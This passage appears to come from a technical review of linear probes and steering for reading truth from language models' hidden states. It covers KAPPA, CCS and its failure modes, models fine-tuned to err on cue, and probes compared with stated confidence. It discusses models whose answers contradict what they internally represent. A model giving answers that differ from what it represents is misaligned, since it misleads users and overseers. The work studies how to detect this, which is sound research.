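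### Copying the probe's answer into the model

Adding the same vector to every hidden state is crude, because it makes the same change whether the model was about to be right or wrong. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) instead calculate a different change for each question in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They studied instruction-tuned models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so their results may not carry over to base models.

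They train two linear probes on the same hidden state. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these are the columns of the matrices $W_k$ and $W_p$. Leaving out the constants, their method, KAPPA, replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + W_p\,(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}\,(W_k^\top h - W_p^\top h)$$

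The last bracket is the difference between the two probes' scores. The rest of the formula converts this difference into the smallest change to $h$ that makes the prediction scores equal the knowledge scores. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, the prediction score for option A followed by the knowledge score for A. KAPPA then changes (−1, 2) to (2, 2), so a model that was going to reject A now favours it.

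On *TruthfulQA* in multiple-choice form, KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the 76.3% that the knowledge probe scored. Adding a fixed class-mean vector gave 62.3%. Qwen improved less, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe scored 80.1%.

Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a mismatch between what the model encodes and what it predicts. Their experiment supports part of this by showing that the correct option is often decodable when the model picks a wrong one, and that changing the prediction scores changes the answer. But KAPPA takes the output of a probe trained on the correct answers and writes it into the part of the hidden state that controls the choice. Accuracy would also rise if KAPPA wrote in scores from an answer key, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the knowledge directions, or that it would have used them if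 nothing had interfered.

Testing that would require changing the knowledge scores without changing the prediction scores at that layer, then checking whether later layers changed the answer.

A direction that represents correctness in general should work on more than one dataset. Many transfers between datasets had little effect or made results worse, though some between similar tasks helped. When Qwen wrote free-form answers instead of choosing an option, KAPPA raised its accuracy on *TruthfulQA* only from 41.7% to 44.2%, and slightly lowered it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This suggests that much of what the knowledge probes learn is specific to one kind of question.

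### A case where steering mostly failed

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model's written replies flagged 65 of those 144 (45.1%), while linear probes on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982. Interventions did little to close this gap.

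Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but they get that number by subtracting a detection rate from an AUC. The 45.1% detection rate is also probably too low. They counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained certain keywords, and a refined version of this check raised it to 72.9%.

The AUC may also be inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probes already reached 0.954 at layer 3, as one might expect if style or vocabulary did much to distinguish hazardous cases from benign ones. Some real gap may remain, but it's hard to know its size from these numbers.

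They tried three kinds of intervention on Qwen:

- The most successful was adding a steering vector at layer 23. At the highest strength it corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. At a tenth of that strength it corrected 5 and lost 5, about the same as a random direction.
- Shifting the last token's hidden state at layer 22 corrected 16 and lost 5 at its highest strength.
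- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features, gave them 3,695 features associated with hazards. Raising the top 20 of these changed none of the outputs.

The same paper also tested Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Suppressing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts did about as well.

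In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions. These results are poor by that standard, since even the best method left 60 of Qwen's 79 misses uncorrected. They are less informative about whether the model uses its representation of hazards, because Basu and colleagues built the steering vector from the difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. That vector lay about 60 degrees from the direction that separates hazardous cases from benign ones.

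### What a failed intervention shows

A failed intervention shows only that one edit, at one place and one strength, did not produce the desired answer. The model may not use the information, but there are other possible explanations. The direction could be wrong, as in the example where logistic regression classified perfectly but found a direction 45 degrees off. The push could be too weak to outweigh other influences favouring the old answer. Or the same information could be present at other tokens or layers, allowing later computation to recover it. Basu and colleagues favour this last explanation for the sparse autoencoder.

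Their edits might also have had no effect because they never reached the model, which is worth checking. Edits to a middle layer usually change at least some of the outputs, but raising random features had no effect either, and neither did doubling the strength.

If an intervention fails, the information is still present, since the probe has decoded it, and a different edit might still change the output. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studies models that answer impossible maths and coding questions even though their hidden states distinguish these from ordinary questions before the answer begins. Steering either way along the direction that marks a question as impossible changed how the models handled such questions, while steering along random directions did not. The later layers could therefore respond to this information, although without steering it often failed to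 stop the models from answering.

If adding a truth direction failed to change a model's answer to a question, the failure would be more informative alongside a positive control. Suppose adding the same direction reliably switched the model's verdict on the corresponding statement from FALSE to TRUE. A bad direction or a faulty edit would then be an unlikely explanation, and it would be reasonable to suspect that the model doesn't use that direction when it answers the question.

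## Can a truth direction be found without labels?

Fitting a probe to labelled statements requires someone to know which statements are true, which rules out questions nobody can answer. If the labels contain a common mistake, the probe may also learn what people believe rather than what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without truth labels. It relies on "no" being the wrong answer whenever "yes" is the right one. In a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns argued that such methods scale better than those that need labels and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge.

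Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) often finds a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones without using labels. But probes trained with labels are considerably more accurate, and CCS cannot distinguish truth from other features that reverse when the answer does.

### Building contrast pairs

The researcher completes each question in two ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair must be true, but the researcher doesn't have to know which. The model processes both texts, and the researcher takes the last token's hidden state from each.

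These two hidden states differ in truth, but also because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give opposite verdicts on every pair and look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the two groups separately. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. (They also rescale the states, which matters less.)

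Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one.

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats birds? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats birds? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The average "Yes" state is (5, 0) and the average "No" state is (−5, 0), so the subtraction removes the answer word and leaves truth.

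This works because "yes" is the right answer to only one of the two questions. If it were the right answer to both, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the subtraction would turn every state into (0, 0). Burns and colleagues used labels to balance the right answers in their datasets. Someone without labels would have to hope that the right answers were roughly balanced.

### Fitting the probe

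The probe has the same form as a labelled one, $p=\sigma(\theta^\top \tilde h+b)$, where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state. It gives each pair two probabilities of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. CCS chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

$$\underbrace{\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

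The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero. To answer the question, the researcher averages the two estimates of "yes":

$$\tilde p=\tfrac12\big[p^++(1-p^-)\big]$$

If $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the consistency loss is $(0.9-0.8)^2=0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2=0.04$, and the prediction is 0.85, or "yes". A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, so the first pair of probabilities has the lower total CCS loss. The confidence loss wouldn't be enough by itself, since a probe could bring it to 0 by giving every text a probability of 0.

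Swapping the two probabilities, so that $p^+=0.2$ and $p^-=0.9$, leaves both losses the same but changes the prediction to 0.15, or "no". CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set.

They also describe a way to avoid those labels in principle. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This only works if the model also represents the truth of joined statements.

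### How accurate CCS was

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, using about nine prompts for each dataset. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The table shows average accuracy for the other five. "Balanced" means they moved the cut-off for the model's outputs until the model gave each of the two answers equally often. The principal-component method is a simpler alternative to CCS that also uses contrast pairs.

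| Model | Outputs | Outputs, balanced | CCS | Principal component | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| Average | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

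CCS beat the raw outputs by 8.4 points on average, but beat the balanced outputs by only 4.0. Most of that smaller lead comes from T5, where CCS beat the balanced outputs by 12.7 points. Without T5, the average lead over the balanced outputs would be about 1.9 points.

T5 isn't a base model in the sense used here, since it was mainly pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. The T5 comparison also involves two different parts of the network. CCS used hidden states from the encoder, which processed the question together with a proposed answer, while the outputs came from the decoder.

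GPT-J is the only one of the five models trained purely to predict the next token. CCS beat GPT-J's balanced outputs by 5.7 points, but was only 61.7% accurate. The labelled probe was 16.4 points better than CCS, so CCS missed a lot of linearly decodable information.

Many of the datasets also have little to do with factual knowledge. Their tasks include judging whether a review is positive, identifying a text's topic and choosing the more plausible end to a story, so a text often counts as "true" because it ends with the right category.

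Still, CCS seems to pick up something that these tasks share. A probe fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy when Burns and colleagues tested it on other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately. CCS can also be much more accurate than a model's outputs. In one test, they used DeBERTa without the fine-tuning used for the table and placed the label before the review, so that the last token's output would carry little information about sentiment. Balanced answers from that output were 71.6% accurate, compared with 93.7% for CCS.

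### The misleading-prefix test

A method for finding what a model represents as true should keep working when the prompt makes the model's answers worse. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting seven questions with absurd answers before each task. One of the answers was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon.

The prefix seems to have worked as intended on UnifiedQA, a tuned model. It cut the accuracy of the balanced outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix had much less effect on the other models, and GPT-J's balanced outputs became 3.2 points more accurate. Seven unrelated trivia questions push a model toward wrong answers much less strongly than the forty wrong examples of the same task that Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J.

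It also isn't clear that UnifiedQA was imitating the falsehoods. Burns and colleagues note that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the strange format might have caused the drop in accuracy. CCS was also less stable when it used hidden states from the decoder instead of the encoder. With decoder states, the misleading prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as it lowered the outputs' accuracy. The test is evidence that some hidden states can remain informative when the outputs become less accurate, but it provides little evidence about base models or deliberate falsehood.

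### Why consistency does not pick out truth

The case for CCS depends on the assumption that few features other than truth are consistent and confident across contrast pairs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question can meet both conditions.

Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be anything, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Now take a probe with $p^+=h(q)$ and $p^-=1-h(q)$. Its losses are

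$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0$$

$$\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The averaged prediction is $h(q)$, so this probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal, even though its CCS loss is zero.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem starts from any existing probe and any other way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no". Replacing both probabilities with one minus their value wherever the probe's answer disagrees with that sorting produces a new probe. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has the same loss as the old one.

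With the pair 0.9 and 0.2, the replacement gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is still 0.01, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it depends on how close the probabilities are to 0 and not on how close they are to 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.01 both before and after. Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ instead would also work, and would leave even the original loss unchanged.

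The theorems show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe tracks truth, but not that CCS will find the wrong property in practice. A linear probe can't express every way of sorting the questions, and the fitting procedure favours some directions over others. If truth is usually the most prominent feature that differs within a pair, CCS could still work well.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to CCS's prompts to see what it does when another feature is prominent. They fitted each method 50 times from different random starting points. Their main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model.

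In the first experiment, a random half of the film-review prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy at judging the reviews fell to about 50% for CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still judge the reviews, so the model's internal states still contained that information.

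*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how this word could mislead CCS even though both texts in a pair end in the same one. Suppose the model also represents a combination of the label and the extra word. This feature is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its average is zero for both labels, so normalization leaves it in place. The two texts in a pair always have opposite values, so a probe that uses this feature can be perfectly consistent and confident while calling every Banana review positive and every Shed review negative.

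Real datasets rarely contain anything like this, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

The probes may have detected only whether the label matched the word used earlier for Alice's opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, so this result doesn't establish that the probes read a representation of her beliefs. The prompt also encourages agreement with her, so representing whether the next speaker agrees would help a base model predict the text. Detecting either feature would be a problem for someone who wanted to know what the model represents as true.

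In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt's examples showed her identifying topics correctly, except that she refused to label anything a company because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer she would have given for companies, but still did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the right answer.

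The distractions had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times in the prompt to get a clear effect, whereas stating it once was enough for Chinchilla and the untuned T5. Encouraging results from tuned models may therefore not hold for base models.

### What the consistency loss adds

Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs. The principal-component method subtracts the normalized "No" state from the normalized "Yes" state in each pair, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Questions on one side of zero get one answer, and the rest get the other. The method averaged 70.1% accuracy in the tests by Burns and colleagues, compared with 71.2% for CCS, although it does not explicitly require probabilities to add up to one.

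The two methods are more alike than they look. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Normalization makes the average of each zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=E[X^2]+E[Y^2]-2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Laurito and colleagues use this to explain why CCS tends to find whichever feature varies most between the two texts. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed on more questions than their accuracies alone would predict.

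CCS probes don't always satisfy the consistency condition on new questions, either. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, points out that a probe giving 0.4 to every text would have a total loss of 0.2, since $(0.4-0.6)^2+0.4^2=0.2$. On test questions, the CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.2. The probes often classified both texts in a pair as true, or both as false. They could still be accurate because the averaged prediction depends only on which text gets the higher probability.

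Roger also compared CCS with untrained random probes, which averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The free choice of sign explains part of this, because a probe that is right 25% of the time becomes right 75% of the time when its answers are reversed. But coin-flipping on 400 test questions would average only about 52% with the same choice of sign. Truth, or something closely related to it, must therefore account for much of the variation in these hidden states, so that many directions pick it up.

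Burns replied in a comment on Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts the error rate to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would reach 75% on most models and datasets. Roger had used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. So 75% is a better baseline than 50% for those models and datasets, but probably not for harder questions.

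CCS also doesn't find a unique direction. Roger fitted a probe, then fitted another at right angles to it, and continued for 20 rounds. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly from round to round. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions, and that choosing the one that represents the model's beliefs might require a lot of extra information.

That conclusion may be too strong, because directions at right angles can still detect the same difference. If true statements sit at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), either number alone separates them perfectly. Burns made a related point in his reply, asking whether the 20 probes sort statements in roughly the same way. Roger's own results give this some support, since removing the class-mean direction from the hidden states reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance. One direction therefore contained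 all the linearly available information, but finding it required labels.

For base models, the results also depend on which layer is probed. When Roger added "That's right!" to the end of the text, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while a probe trained on labels did not. Eight layers earlier, the added words affected CCS less. Roger suggests that GPT-J's last layer mostly keeps information useful for predicting the next token, which would make truth less prominent there. Burns and colleagues used the last layer, so their GPT-J result may understate how well CCS can work. However, they found that, without a suffix, CCS did only very slightly better in the middle layers.

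### Removing distractions by clustering

If a prominent feature misleads CCS, one remedy is to remove it before fitting the probe. To do this, Laurito and colleagues average the two hidden states in each pair and group pairs with similar averages. Each pair has one true text and one false text, so truth should cancel in the average. A word like "Banana" that appears in both texts doesn't cancel, so the pairs should form a Banana cluster and a Shed cluster.

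They then normalize each cluster separately. Within the Banana cluster, the combined feature is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one. Subtracting each group's average from its own texts sets the feature to zero for all of them, so CCS can no longer use it.

The table gives accuracy on Mistral-7B with ordinary and clustered normalization. The last two rows use CommonClaim, a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions. The "careful" prompt adds an instruction to interpret the claims literally and avoid myths.

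| Test | CCS, ordinary → clustered | Principal component, ordinary → clustered | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% → 77% | 51% → 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% → 77% | 68% → 69% | 85% |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66% → 65% | 66% → 66% | 81% |
| Claims, careful prompt | 73% → 74% | 79% → 79% | 81% |

Clustering clearly helps when the distraction is random words. When the distraction is Alice's opinion, clustering helps CCS but hardly changes the principal-component method. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion, even with ordinary normalization. On three models, Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result in which probes adopted her unstated bias against companies. CCS's failures therefore vary a good deal between models.

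For the claims, the careful instruction made the correct answers easier to find without labels. It didn't make them more decodable, since the labelled probe was equally accurate with both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar effect on Chinchilla with *TruthfulQA*. They argue that if these label-free methods detected a model's knowledge, an instruction to interpret questions literally shouldn't matter.

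Clustering can't help when the competing feature is itself a belief. Suppose a model represents both whether a claim is true and whether a superstitious person would accept it. Both features reverse when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", so they cancel in the average and normalization doesn't remove them. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have many such features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps predict internet text. They think future methods that add more consistency conditions will also have this problem, since other people's beliefs can be consistent too.

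The method also assumes that a pair's average contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation. It could fail on film reviews, because the review appears in both texts and the average may still reflect its sentiment. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, normalizing each cluster would erase the answer.

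### Models trained to be wrong on cue

In most tests of CCS, nobody can be sure that a model represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this easier to check by fine-tuning eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 24 + 31 = 65.

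The main test used probes fitted to Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. Mallen and colleagues measured how far each probe's AUC rose from a floor, set by a probe trained to copy Bob, towards a ceiling, set by a labelled probe on Alice's hard questions:

$$\frac{\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. CCS and the principal-component method each recovered 54% of the difference, for an AUC of about 0.71. A labelled probe using the same contrast pairs recovered 75%.

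This is better evidence than the misleading-prefix test, since the models had learned to give particular wrong answers and the probes still often tracked the right ones. When CCS and the principal-component method worked well on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked well on Bob's hard ones too. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, and in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's wrong output. But the researchers made the task easier by fitting the probes only where they knew the model would answer truthfully, and by using labels to choose the sign.

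The supposed advantage of an unsupervised method is that it can use any questions, including those nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues therefore also fitted the probes to all the questions, easy and hard, from both Alice and Bob. CCS then recovered only 15% of the difference and the principal-component method 36%, even though the researchers still used correct labels to choose the sign. One plausible reason is that the contrast between the two characters became a distraction, much like "Banana" and "Shed".

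Varying the prompt wording caused similar problems. On a version of Mistral 7B trained with many prompt templates instead of one, the share that CCS recovered from Alice's easy questions fell from 67% to −1%, while the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every prompt instead ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%. The principal-component method recovered 67% even when Mallen and colleagues fitted it to all the questions. The shared ending may have made factual correctness more prominent in the hidden states. If so, the researchers were partly specifying the target through the prompt rather than through labels.

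## On which questions do probes beat the stated answer?

In base models, probes have beaten a good output-based score on maths problems and on pronoun puzzles involving gender stereotypes, but hardly at all on trivia. A probe that is 5 percentage points more accurate than the query could have corrected the query's answers on 5% of the questions and introduced no errors, or corrected 15% and introduced errors on 10%.

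### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues sort disagreements by how much probability each method gives to the right answer. If the query gives it 0.05 and the probe gives it 0.55, the query is confidently wrong and the probe only slightly favors the right answer. They call this "confabulation", and would call it "deception" if the probe gave 0.95 instead.

Heterogeneity can only be seen across many questions. On some, the query might give the right answer a probability of 0.45 and the probe 0.95, while on others the figures might be reversed. The probe then has the higher average if there are more questions of the first kind.

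Only "deception" describes a model that clearly represents one answer and clearly gives another. To find out how common it is, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J and a smaller base model, GPT2-XL, on BoolQ, CREAK and SciQ. SciQ is a set of science exam questions, and for each one they kept the right answer and one wrong one. They also combined the two methods in a weighted average, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples.

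| Questions | Model | Query | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

For GPT-J, only the query was right on at least 1.9% of SciQ questions. A weighted average of the probe and the query scored 1.9 points higher than the probe, and with two possible answers, the average can only be right if at least one of the methods is. The probe scored 4.5 points higher than the query, so only the probe must have been right on at least 6.4% of questions. Liu and colleagues found that on BoolQ and SciQ, cases where only the query was right were nearly as common as cases where only the probe was, and that the two rarely contradicted each other confidently.

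Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception". This is weak evidence, because the queries scored close to guessing there. If a poor prompt makes the query confident but no more accurate than a coin flip, the query will confidently contradict the probe on about half of the questions that the probe gets confidently right, whatever the model represents. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template, so they couldn't rule this out. CREAK also produced many cases in which the probe, not the query, was wrong.

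### How calibration can raise accuracy

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to better calibration. Better calibration can improve accuracy when it changes which answer gets the higher probability, though a method can be overconfident on every question and still pick the right answers. Suppose the query gives "true" a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 claims, only 45 of which are true, so it gets 45 right. A calibrated probe that can't tell these claims apart gives "true" a probability of 0.45 on each, answers "false" every time and gets 55 right, ten more than the query, even though it identifies none of the true claims.

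GPT-J's probes were well calibrated, while its queries were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK, so gains of this kind were possible on both. But the probe led by only 0.7 points on BoolQ, compared with 4.5 on SciQ, where the queries were reasonably well calibrated. Calibration may therefore explain many of the individual disagreements, but it doesn't explain the size of the gap very well.

Probes have an advantage in calibration because they learn from labelled examples how often each kind of answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in newer models that forecast events, probes were also much better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. These models were all post-trained, and the probes had again learned from labelled examples, with 11,835 training forecasts for each of two GLM models.

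### Giving the model the same help

A fairer comparison lets the model learn from examples too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK. On BoolQ the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead, which puts the fine-tuned model at about 61%, no better than before fine-tuning.

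In a talk about the work of Liu and colleagues, co-author Stephen Casper attributed the probes' better calibration to this difference in training. He also said that the fine-tuned model again did better in unpublished experiments that used a contrast-consistency objective instead of labels.

The change on CREAK is the most informative, because fine-tuning raised query accuracy from 51.1% to about 67.5%. The probe's lead on CREAK is therefore poor evidence that the model has knowledge its outputs could never express. The gain doesn't establish that the original model already had the information, since fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network and may have taught it something new.

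### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with several output-based scores and found that the probes' advantage depends heavily on the questions. Only three of the 11 models studied are base models, all of them GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters. The other eight are instruction-tuned, although the paper's main tables leave "Instruct" out of their names.

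Each model received *TruthfulQA* questions, each with a correct or incorrect answer already filled in. The table gives the AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "yes" or "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary.

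| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M (base) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355M (base) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B (tuned) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B (tuned) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The gap nearly vanished on more ordinary questions, at least for the tuned Qwen2-7B, the only model they tested this way. P(True) scored 0.95 on SciQ, 0.93 on CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and 0.93 on FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking. The internal score, which depends on whether a hidden state lies closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones, reached 0.97, 0.91 and 0.96. In the same test on *TruthfulQA*, P(True) scored 0.48 and the internal score 0.93. (The 0.48 is well below the 0.64 in the table for the same model, so P(True) seems sensitive to details of the set-up.)

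Cho and colleagues attribute the contrast to the design of *TruthfulQA*, whose questions tend to elicit confident mistakes. If a model gives a misconception a high probability, the misconception will also get a high output-based score. This explanation is plausible for Qwen, since P(True) worked well on the other three datasets. It is less clear for GPT-2, because a small base model might be bad at judging any proposed answer, misconception or not. The table also includes no classifier trained only on the answers' wording.

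### Errors in a model's own answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on base models. The study tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered questions freely, and a probe then predicted whether its answer was correct.

How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer tokens are the ones in "Hartford". For the tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token of the whole reply to the last exact answer token raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. For the base Mistral, the same move raised AUC by only 0.01 on trivia, but from 0.82 to 0.96 on maths problems.

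An output-based score can also use just these tokens, most simply by taking the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the exact answer. The table compares this score with the probe in the two base models.

| Questions | Mistral-7B, lowest probability | Mistral-7B, probe | Llama-3-8B, lowest probability | Llama-3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
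| HotpotQA (multi-step facts) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Movie roles | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Maths problems | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Winobias (pronouns) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The size of the gap therefore depends on which output-based score the researcher picks. P(True) reached only 0.56 for the base Mistral on TriviaQA, even when the prompt contained just the exact answer. The probe beats P(True) by 0.28 but does not beat the lowest token probability. This difference also makes it more likely that GPT-2's poor P(True) results on *TruthfulQA* came partly from the method.

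Probes show their largest advantage on Winobias. In one of its sentences, "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the model has to work out that "she" is the developer. A model that follows gender stereotypes can be confidently wrong here, so its token probabilities are little help in detecting the error.

A probe can predict errors without representing the right answer, by detecting which questions a model tends to get wrong. Some of the signal seems to come from this. When Orgad and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, AUC was already 0.78 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama on Winobias, and 0.83 and 0.80 on maths. Probes on the answer tokens did better, so the hidden states there contain information beyond the question's difficulty.

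Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict the pattern from the hidden states of the answer the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. On trivia, the probes could identify questions that the two base models usually got right (AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86) and questions that drew more than ten different answers (0.90 and 0.89). They were poor at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 for both models), which are the errors one would most want a probe to catch.

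### Choosing among sampled answers

The same probes can choose an answer by taking the highest-scoring of the 30 samples. For example, when asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the tuned Mistral wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer.

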